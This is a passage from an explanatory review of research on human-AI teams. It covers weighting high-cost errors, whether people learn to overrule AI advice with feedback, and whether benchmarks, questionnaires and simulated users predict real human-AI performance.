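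In the quiz tournament described earlier, the AI's stated confidence was a poor guide to whose answer to choose, perhaps because confidence scores from different systems were not comparable. Yáñez and colleagues avoided this problem by learning a separate weight for each model from its past answers.

Groups can benefit in a similar way. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises a study that combined diagnoses by doctors and five AI models on more than 2,100 written cases. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the doctors, but adding doctors made the diagnoses more accurate. Groups with several doctors and several models did best. When the AI models failed, doctors often knew the right answer. The researchers simulated these groups from separate diagnoses, so no doctor had to decide whether to believe an AI.

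In both studies, people's judgements contained useful information that the AI's lacked. Neither study shows that people will use that information well when they see the AI's answer, and the meta-analysis suggests that they often don't. A team might therefore do better if people answer before seeing the AI's answer and software combines the two answers.

This approach may not improve on an AI that is vastly better than people, and as Yáñez and colleagues point out, a partner who is never wrong needs no team. They therefore deliberately chose models that were not the best available, and cases on which the AI's lead over people was relatively small. The models in both studies are also now old. With a current model, gains would depend on whether people still correctly answer some of the cases it gets wrong, and whether their confidence shows which ones.

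### When some errors cost more than others

The comparisons above treat every error as equally bad. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that account for the expected harm from different errors, because in work such as radiology a rare mistake can be extremely harmful. A person who makes the team slightly less accurate may still be worth including if they prevent such mistakes.

In the running example, AI alone makes 200 errors and each of the three teams makes 220. In 100 cases the person is right and the AI is wrong. Suppose these are tumours of a kind the AI has not learned to recognise, and missing one counts as *k* ordinary errors. AI alone misses all 100 and makes 100 other errors, so its weighted error total is 100*k* + 100.

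The middling person, who keeps their own right answer in 60 of the 100 cases, misses 40 tumours and makes 180 other errors, for a weighted total of 40*k* + 180. If a missed tumour counts as five ordinary errors (*k* = 5), the total is 600 for AI alone and 380 for this team. The team's total is lower than that of AI alone whenever *k* is above 80/60, or about 1.33.

| | Cost if *k* = 1 | Cost if *k* = 2 | Cost if *k* = 5 |
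|---|---|---|---|
| **Person alone** | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| **AI alone** | 200 | 300 | 600 |
| **Stubborn person with AI** | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| **Middling person with AI** | 220 | 260 | 380 |
| **Deferential person with AI** | 220 | 320 | 620 |

The value of *k* also changes which partner is better. Once *k* is above 2, the person alone does better than the AI alone, because the person never misses one of these tumours. At *k* = 5, the middling person's team easily beats the AI alone but does worse than that person alone. This team beats both of its members only when *k* is between about 1.33 and 3.

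The stubborn person's team beats both members working alone whenever *k* is above 1.2, while the deferential person's team never beats the AI. All three teams are equally accurate, so an evaluator who reported only accuracy would miss the difference between them.

The example favors people, because the person gets every high-stakes case right and the AI gets every one wrong. If the high-stakes cases were spread evenly over all 1,000, the AI would stay ahead of the three teams however heavily those cases were weighted. If they were among the 200 cases that only the AI gets right, its lead would grow. An evaluator therefore has to find out where the serious errors occur, and should set their weight before seeing the results. Otherwise, the evaluator could easily choose a value of *k* that makes the preferred option win.

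The comparison should also count people's time. At *k* = 5, the team with the middling person saves 220 units compared with AI alone, but the person has to judge 1,000 cases. If an ordinary error counts as one unit, the team is worth having only if the time spent on each judgement counts as less than 0.22 units.

### Whether AI benchmarks should include people

The choice of baseline may also affect which AI systems companies build. Kulveit and colleagues make this argument in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They observe that AI researchers usually consider a problem solved when an AI working alone beats a human score. Developers then compete on such tests, which Kulveit and colleagues believe directs their work towards replacing people.

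The argument is both economic and technical. Economists distinguish technologies that make workers more productive from those that replace them, and the second kind can lower wages and increase inequality. The technical concern is that tests of AI alone give developers little reason to improve the abilities a partner needs. An AI can do well on most of them without asking a clarifying question, admitting uncertainty or helping anyone learn. These tests can also miss dangers. To assess whether an AI could help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator has to consider what the person and the AI could do together.

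Kulveit and colleagues do not want to abandon tests of AI alone. A self-driving car, for instance, has to be safe without help, even though it shares the road with human drivers. They propose three tiers of evaluation:

1. **AI alone**, as a fast and cheap check of basic abilities.
2. **Substitutes for a human team**, such as simulated users, to compare designs quickly at moderate cost.
3. **Teams with real people**, mainly for systems that are close to release.

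The obvious objection is that recruiting people and getting ethical approval takes much longer than running a program on a fixed set of questions, and could slow research down. Kulveit and colleagues reply that most versions of an AI would never need the third tier, and that laboratories could share the equipment and software for it. They point to LMArena, a public ranking based on votes by volunteers, and to the companies that recruit patients for clinical trials. They accept that simulated users probably underrepresent human biases, tiredness and emotions, and would not replace real participants with them.

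Some AI researchers might also object that studying how people use AI belongs to human-computer interaction, a separate field that already has methods for it. The paper answers that building an AI that can adapt to a partner is a technical problem for AI research. The existing methods also often rely on questionnaires or trained observers, which would be impractical for a public ranking with hundreds of entries. Researchers would need measures that software can calculate from records of the work, and would first have to validate those measures.

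People also vary, which makes results harder to reproduce. Testing the same people under several conditions can reduce this problem, but differences in their skill at using AI remain a difficulty. If one company's testers had used chatbots every day for years and another's had not, the first company's AI might score higher without being a better partner. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that researchers start by learning to measure this skill.

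The paper's technical argument is stronger than its economic one. It gives reasons to think new benchmarks would lead developers to improve neglected abilities, but no direct evidence that they would make companies replace fewer workers. A company that can save a salary by automating a job has a reason to do so whatever the benchmarks measure.

Better team evaluations could speed up the replacement of workers by AI. If AI alone resolved the most problems in the software study that Kulveit and colleagues propose, an employer might use the result to justify removing the developers. The study would also measure time, code quality and the developers' unaided skill before and after the work, so the employer would at least know more about what it would lose by removing them.

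## Whether people can learn when to overrule an AI

A person who knows things the AI does not can improve a team's decisions only by overruling the AI in the right cases. If people can learn to recognise those cases, better training or a better display could raise scores on the reliance measures described earlier. Otherwise, low scores will stay low whatever designers try, and an employer would do better to divide the cases between people and AI or let the AI decide them all.

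People catch some of an AI's mistakes, but researchers disagree about whether they can learn to catch more without also rejecting more of its good advice.

### Accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a large rating study, gives reason for pessimism. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets related to checking AI systems. In some datasets, people judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, and in others whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three people judged each item without help, and three more judged it with each of two kinds of AI help. The researchers took the most common answer in each set of three as the human answer.

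Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%, but it made different mistakes. For example, people correctly refused 48 dangerous household tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Across all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong 12.7% of the time, so overruling Sonnet in exactly those cases would give the maximum possible accuracy of 78.0%.

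To see whether AI help preserved these useful corrections, Shi and colleagues split people's accuracy by whether the AI was right. Overall accuracy is made up of two parts:

accuracy = (share of cases the AI gets right × people's accuracy on them) + (share it gets wrong × people's accuracy on them)

Take the middling person from the running example, who gets 700 of the 1,000 cases right alone and 780 with advice:

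| | Alone | With the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| **800 cases the AI gets right** | 600 (75%) | 720 (90%) |
| **200 cases the AI gets wrong** | 100 (50%) | 60 (30%) |
| **All 1,000 cases** | 700 (70%) | 780 (78%) |

Overall accuracy rises by 8 points, but accuracy on the AI's errors falls from 50% to 30%. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that the person corrects 40 fewer of the AI's mistakes. The ceiling also falls from 900 to 860, because in those 40 cases neither the AI nor the advised person has the right answer.

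An evaluator can calculate the split by comparing one group that has the AI with another that does not. The measures that Schemmer and colleagues use instead require people to answer before they see the advice.

Following an AI's generally good advice means accepting some errors that a person would have corrected. Even the ideal decision-maker in the earlier photograph example is right on only 70 of the AI's 200 errors, or 35%, because she follows the AI on sharp photographs, including the 30 on which the person would have corrected its error.

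Higher accuracy on the AI's errors also doesn't always mean that someone has learned when to overrule it. Suppose the middling person becomes more suspicious and keeps 80 of their 100 right answers when the AI is wrong, but takes its good advice in only 80 cases instead of 120. Their accuracy on the AI's errors rises to 40%, but their total number of right answers falls to 760. If they had still taken the good advice in 120 cases, the total would have risen to 800. To tell whether someone has learned when to overrule the AI or has only become more suspicious, an evaluator needs their results both when the AI is wrong and when it is right.

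### What happened when people had help

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table compares people's answers with the same model's answers when it worked alone. The percentages for items the AI got right are calculated from the published results.

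| | All items | Items the AI got right | Items the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No help, compared with Sonnet** | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| **Three possible answers from Sonnet** | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| **No help, compared with Gemini** | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| **Question in parts from Gemini** | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

With Sonnet's help, people's overall accuracy fell by only about 0.8 points. They gained about 4.8 points on items that Sonnet got right but lost about 5.6 on items it got wrong. Those losses lowered the ceiling for people and Sonnet together from 78.0% to about 72.4%. The ceiling is the accuracy they would reach if the correct answer were chosen whenever either of them had it.

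One item shows how this could happen. A user had asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones, and people had to choose between two nearly identical replies. The user had preferred the reply that ended with a question about a film, and all three people without help chose it too. All three people who saw Sonnet's argument that this question was out of place chose the other reply. They could not see the earlier conversation, where the film had presumably come up, so Sonnet's objection was sensible given the information they had.

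The comparison is observational. The researchers ran the three conditions as separate online studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so the people who had help may have differed from those who did not. The split also uses the answers each model gave alone, which sometimes differed from the advice people saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web when they worked alone but not when they helped people. On one of these, a set of factual questions, accuracy with Sonnet's help fell by 26.3 points, which may be due as much to poor advice as to people's poor judgement.

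If people cannot choose well between their own answer and the AI's, software might choose for them. Shi and colleagues tested several automatic rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better partner. Some combinations improved on the better partner, but most of these gains were well below the maximum possible. With Gemini, one rule always chose the AI's answer, so it missed all 418 test items on which only the unaided people were right.

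The rules failed partly because people did not consistently do better than the AI when it was unsure. When Sonnet was unsure and only one partner was right, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times on questions about culture. On reasoning puzzles, people were right 11 times and Sonnet 17 times. A similar approach worked in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system because people were clearly better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. Dividing the work is therefore not a safe fallback if people can't learn when to overrule the AI.

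### Fewer people admit that they don't know

People can overrule an AI without knowing the right answer, by rejecting its answer and saying "I don't know". Many experiments do not measure this, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five that did, with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong.

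In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask an AI. Across all conditions in which correct answers earned no money, people without AI were right 27.5% of the time and people with AI 9.2%. So besides filling gaps in what people knew, the AI led some of them to give up answers they would have got right.

Press reports made the result look slightly neater than it was. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reported a fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% alongside a rise in confidence from 30% to 76%. The confidence figures come from a different experiment, in which "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. These answers became less common with AI in all five experiments, but their rate without AI varied from 17% to 44%.

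Paying people to be careful helped a little. In one experiment, participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and saw a reminder before every question. With AI available, payment raised "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8% and right answers from 11% to 16%. People also asked for the AI's advice less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong, but participants did not know this. Several stronger models often got five of the six questions right when the researchers tried them, so it was not foolish to expect a right answer. Participants also had only six questions and no feedback, so they had little chance to find out how bad the advice was. The experiments are good evidence of how people treat an unfamiliar AI, but they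 do not show whether people could learn to treat it differently. It is also unknown whether "I don't know" answers fall as sharply when the AI is usually right.

### Most experiments gave people no chance to learn

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to most of the earlier research. It re-examines the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which had found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the 74 papers gave any participants outcome feedback, which means telling them the right answer after each case. Only three of those ten examined how people's use of the AI changed over the session.

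People need feedback to find out when they have followed bad advice. It can teach them how well they and the AI perform, and which features of a case are associated with the AI's mistakes. Feedback may also make explanations more useful. The radiologist in the earlier example can learn which highlights are associated with the AI's mistakes only by finding out which of its answers were wrong.

Berger and colleagues compared conditions with and without feedback, using the same standardised scale as the meta-analysis. A positive number on this scale means that the team did better than either the human or the AI alone.

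| | Results | Synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No feedback** | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| **Feedback** | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| **Explanations, no feedback** | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| **Explanations and feedback** | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

(A 95% credible interval is the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, according to the statistical model.)

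When the AI gave explanations, synergy was negative if people received no feedback and positive if they did. The difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

The case for feedback is weaker than the difference of 0.60 suggests. The positive figure rests on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero, so teams with both explanations and feedback may not have beaten their better member. The analysis is also correlational, because none of the studies randomly varied whether people received feedback. Those that gave it may have used easier tasks or better-matched partners. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other factors from the original meta-analysis, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, but unrecorded differences between the studies could still explain it. *Human learning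 is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, suggests that the earlier verdict on teams was too pessimistic. A safer conclusion is that most of the experiments behind that verdict did not test what people can learn.

Average scores could also understate the benefit of feedback, because most studies report one score for the whole session. Someone who learns a pattern by the twentieth of 30 cases can use it on only the last ten.

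### Testing feedback

Two experiments described earlier show that people can learn from feedback when the lesson is simple. In Jones and colleagues' study, people who learned the right answers came to follow a helpful AI much more than one that was always wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game, workers learned to overrule an AI that failed only on certain kinds of object. Most real AI systems are right at least some of the time, and their errors don't follow such a simple pattern.

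Shaw and Nave tested a harder case in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). In three experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. They could consult an AI, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with the AI were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when the AI was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

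The third experiment added payment for right answers and feedback after each problem. According to Shimabukuro (2026), a commentary on the research, the share of wrong AI answers that people overrode rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. Payment and feedback also brought larger gains when the AI was right, so people had not simply become suspicious. But they still accepted more than half of the AI's wrong answers, and they were less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they had no AI.

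The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. Payment may give people a reason to solve the problem themselves, while feedback may show them when they should have. If the improvement came mostly from payment, it might disappear once the bonus ended.

Outcome feedback is also hard to provide in many jobs. A bank that rejects a loan application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps little when it is late or unreliable, or when nothing visible in a case predicts the outcome. An employer could solve part of this problem by training people on cases whose answers are already known, but what they learned would no longer apply if a new version of the AI made different mistakes.

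### Checking an agent's work over two rounds

In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied whether people learn as they work with a coding agent. Thirty-six people each completed six Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that failed the supplied tests, and one with a silent defect that those tests missed. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. To find a silent defect, they had to read the code, compare it with the requirements or try their own examples.

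In the first round, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects, or 28%. They then saw how their first three programs had performed. In the second round, they fixed 18 of 35, or 51%. The improvement is encouraging after a single round of feedback, but every participant received the feedback, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of practice with the agent and the tasks. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, although the researchers balanced their order.

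Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of their success. In 34 of the 43 cases where people failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on these tasks hardly changed between rounds, from 4.17 to 4.09, even though participants had just seen their earlier mistakes. An evaluator who measured trust calibration with a questionnaire would have detected almost none of the substantial learning evident in the number of defects fixed.

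A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a program that had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people may react to a recent failure without learning what kinds of failure to expect.

Knowledge of the work seemed to matter more than familiarity with AI. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If the pattern holds, teaching people to program may improve their oversight of a coding agent more than teaching them about agents, and any loss of programming skill would make their oversight worse.

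### Practice at the task

Practice can make people better at a task without making them better at using advice. Jain and colleagues followed a pool of people who checked facts in several waves of experiments. Their accuracy without AI help rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the last. By then, the AI's evidence no longer helped them, and a display with its reasoning, verdict and confidence hurt their performance.

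As people improve, they have less to learn from an AI, so it is not surprising that the benefit disappeared. The harm is more telling, because someone who knew when to ignore the AI would have done at least as well with it as without it. These people had become better at checking facts, but they still deferred to the AI too often.

Practice may work better if it focuses on cases where the AI was wrong, with people asked to spot the error and then told the answer. Neither the waves of fact-checking nor most of the studies that Berger and colleagues reviewed tested this.

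### Explanations that people can check

Explanations without feedback have a poor record, but some are easier for people to check than others. As noted earlier, search results and quoted evidence helped Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers without misleading them. That finding also comes from separating cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. When the AI was right, people's accuracy was 71.3% without help and 79.3% with the evidence. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 61.5% without help and 64.0% with the evidence, a difference that could be due to chance.

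Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. In the same study, showing people two opposing arguments, one for each answer, avoided this drop but brought no gain. People may have ignored both arguments.

In the study by Shi and colleagues, showing people more possible answers did not solve the problem. On two of the datasets, Sonnet's first choice was sometimes wrong while another of its three suggestions was right. In those cases, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on the other, even though they could not see which one Sonnet preferred. Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer were probably more persuasive than its reasons for the right one.

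A study of court work is more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (July 2026) asked 66 law students to review debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. A court can rule for the debt collector in such a case only if the documents meet certain legal requirements. The students had to check these requirements, including whether the collector owned the debt and had sued in time. They received 80 minutes of training, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI that recommended an answer on each requirement and linked it to quotations in the case file.

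Students with the AI were right on about 94% of the requirements, compared with 88% for those without it, and took 26% less time on each. On six of the seven requirements, students with the AI also did better than the AI alone by one to three points, though this difference was not statistically significant. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but on the requirements it got wrong, students without it were generally right slightly more often.

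The quotations probably helped because checking a date on a highlighted page is much quicker than finding it among 55 pages of documents. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. However, the study did not include an AI that gave recommendations without quotations, so it cannot show how much the quotations contributed.

The study also included few faulty cases. Two of the seven requirements had no defects, and the one about who owned the debt had six in 204 reviews. On several requirements, the change in how many defects students caught was only one or two cases. The study is therefore better evidence that people can work faster and more accurately with a good AI than that they can catch its rare but serious mistakes. Court staff, who have about four minutes per case instead of the students' ten, might check the quotations less carefully.

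### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another common proposal is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. They can then compare the advice with their own answer, and a disagreement may prompt them to look again.

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experienced teachers rated 12 educational videos on ten scales from 1 to 5. They first rated each video alone, then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones at least two points away from the original.

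The teachers agreed less with the planted errors than with the AI's accurate scores. Given a random pair of one planted error and one accurate score, choosing the one the teachers agreed with less would identify the error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers had not altered the AI's scores, the teachers' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw them.

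These results show that experts can notice large mistakes in a subject they know, but not that answering first helped them do so. All the teachers answered before seeing the AI's scores, so there was no comparison group that saw the scores from the start. Part of the improvement may also come from how it was measured, because the researcher who decided the correct scores had read the AI's comments.

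The rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed compared people who answered before seeing the AI's advice with people who saw the advice first. Those who answered first were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI and when to overrule it.

Answering first still preserves the person's independent judgement, whether or not they learn anything. In the running example, the middling person gives up 40 right answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. If the team keeps the first answers, those 40 remain available, and the ceiling stays at 900 instead of falling to 860.

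## Whether cheap measures predict how people and AI work in practice

The experiments on learning to overrule an AI all needed human participants, who take time to recruit and have to be paid. Most evaluators use cheaper methods. They test the AI alone on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions), ask users to fill in a questionnaire, analyse activity logs, or have a language model play the user. Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation that reserve real people mainly for systems close to release, which makes sense only if the cheaper tests catch most problems first.

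Trials with people can also be out of date by the time they are published. The best-known trial of medical chatbots with members of the public collected its data between August and October 2024 and was published in February 2026, after newer models had replaced the ones it tested.

A cheap measure can be useful without predicting exact scores. If it ranks two AI systems in the same order as a trial with people would, a company can use it to choose between them. Researchers can check whether the rankings match by running both kinds of test on the same systems.

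### Testing the AI alone

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions from a standard AI benchmark into conversations. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Online workers answered some of them alone and others with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both of which are now old models. The researchers also asked each model every question 50 times.

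Benchmarks often make a model answer with a single letter. Scores obtained this way differed by an average of 21 percentage points from the accuracy of people using the same model. When the models could answer freely, as a chatbot does, the difference fell to 10 points.

The benchmark ranked the two models correctly but overstated the gap between them when people used them. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o beat Llama by an average of 25 points across the subjects, though Kong and colleagues found a smaller gap in the part of the data they used. GPT-4o's lead was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who answered the question themselves first. These smaller figures are more relevant to someone deciding whether to pay for the larger model.

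The benchmark also poorly predicted which questions people would get right. The correlation between the AI's accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using it was only about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. If people had simply passed on the AI's answers, the correlation would have been at least 0.88, even allowing for the small number of people who answered each question.

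The conversations help explain this, because in only 34% of them the person copied the question almost exactly, received an answer and submitted it. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which people submitted a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36% of these conversations. In the rest it gave a wrong or unclear answer, or none, often because the person had asked a slightly different question or left out something important. Most of these failures therefore happened before anyone had to decide whether to trust the AI, which supports the view that missing shared understanding is the central problem.

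The medical trial found a much larger gap. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge.

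When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and were worse at naming a relevant condition.

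Accuracy was lost both when people described their symptoms and when they used the chatbots' suggestions. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the models worked alone, because people often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. People then failed to pick out the right suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 39% were relevant, which is barely better than choosing at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

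Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions and found almost no relationship between the models' scores and how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone who really had the headache might describe it more fully. Newer models may also ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but did not know whether users would benefit. Repeating the trial with current models would be the most direct way to find out.

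People with medical training seem to get more from a chatbot than the public does. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time and those without it 32.4%. Students probably know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to dismiss. But training does not stop people from following a model's mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions with a model that was sometimes wrong, and they became more accurate overall but also accepted some of its wrong answers. A model's solo score may therefore be a better guide to how much it helps experts than to how much it helps the public, but these studies used different tasks and cannot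 test this directly.

### Asking people how it went

A questionnaire costs less than a trial, but people can be wrong about whether AI helped them. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to reduce their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%.

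In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR concluded that newer tools probably made programmers faster rather than slower, but it did not trust its own estimates of how much. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks they most wanted help with, so the remaining tasks were likely to understate the benefit. Trials of this kind need people who will sometimes work without AI, and such people are harder to find as AI becomes more useful.

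The gap between the programmers' perceived and measured speed is more likely to last than the slowdown itself. An evaluator who had only surveyed them would have reported a 20% gain, with no reason to doubt it.

Questionnaires about trust have a similar weakness. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) argues from earlier experiments that people's stated trust is only weakly related to how they use an AI. People who say they distrust it may still follow it because their employer expects them to, while others say they trust it but ignore it on the cases that matter most. Confidence ratings were also a poor guide to how well people did in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

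A questionnaire can also fail because of its wording. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people spent about 15 minutes using CoSLR, an AI system that helps researchers find, select and summarise published studies. The system pauses at certain points until the user approves its work. Participants rated its usability 3.78 out of 5 on average. They averaged 3.02 when asked how far they trusted its summaries without additional human checking, and 35% answered 4 or 5.

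The researchers did not observe whether anyone checked the system's work, so it is unclear whether a third of users let it through unchecked. As the researchers point out, some participants may have understood "additional" checking to mean checking beyond the required approvals. The researchers also did not measure how accurate the summaries were, so they cannot say whether a rating of 4 was too high.

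The question about time was worse, because it asked how much time the system would save compared with a traditional review and every available answer was a saving. METR's programmers could not have reported their slowdown on such a form even if they had noticed it. Two other questions allowed less favourable answers, and 11% of participants said the tool was less efficient than their usual methods. People who expected larger savings tended to trust unchecked summaries more, although the relationship was weak and none of them had completed a full review.

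Islam and colleagues conclude that a good usability rating is not evidence of good oversight. They suggest making some approvals more demanding, for example by asking the user to open a cited paper before accepting a claim based on it. An evaluator could then also observe whether the user opened the paper. Questionnaires remain the obvious way to learn how tiring the work was or whether people felt in control, because both are matters of how people feel.

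### Letting a language model play the user

These language models, called simulated users, cost little and can repeat the same task hundreds of times without fatigue affecting the results. Kotalwar et al. used simulated colleagues in their archaeology experiment and describe teams with simulated members as a layer between tests of a single agent and studies with real people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of simulated users with people so far. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop, and a language model normally plays the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users on the same tasks. The main comparison used the same agent throughout.

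The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models that simulated users made the tasks easier for the agent. They supplied their name, email address and order number at once, where a person might only say that they need help with a return. They also got angry less often. 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%.

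Zhou and colleagues combine such differences into a score from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they double the smaller of the two rates and divide it by their sum. For politeness, GPT-4o scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. They average these scores within each of four kinds of behaviour, then average the four results with two more scores, which measure how well the simulator matches people's success rates and their ratings of the agent. The best simulator reached 76.0, while separate groups of people reached 92.7 when compared with each other.

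More capable models were not reliably more realistic simulators. In a small test, telling a simulator how people behave, based on the study's findings, made some of its behaviours more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

A harder test is not necessarily a more realistic one. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, describes work by Naous and colleagues in which AI assistants scored considerably worse with user simulators trained on real users' messages, apparently because these exposed weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. Zhou and colleagues also found lower success rates with four specially trained simulators, but they attribute this to the simulators playing the user poorly, and one sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

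Average scores can hide how badly simulated users match real ones. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 of the shop tasks so that an agent's success rates with a simulated user were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With people in the United States, the same agent averaged 45.2%. The two averages were close because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. On tasks where the agent always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, while on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

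Some of this mismatch is to be expected, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and an agent can fail a task five times in a row by chance. There were also only three tasks at each level of difficulty. The differences between groups of people are harder to explain this way, because everyone drew on the same tasks. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Results with the simulated user also matched the second group less closely, with an average error of 20.3 points instead of 11.7. A company that tested only with simulated users could miss that its agent served some customers worse than others.

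The most serious problem with using simulated users to study when people rely on AI may be that their responses reflect too much knowledge. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared the next message in real chatbot conversations with the message a simulator produced. Real users objected more when the assistant challenged an opinion they had stated. The main simulator, a GPT model, changed its behaviour much less in response to such challenges. Whether it objected depended far more on whether the assistant was factually wrong, and it sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Another GPT model and two Claude models behaved more like real users.

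A simulated user who can spot the AI's mistakes is a poor stand-in for a person who cannot. Bean and colleagues found this when they replaced their participants with language models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot alone** | 94.9% | 56.3% |
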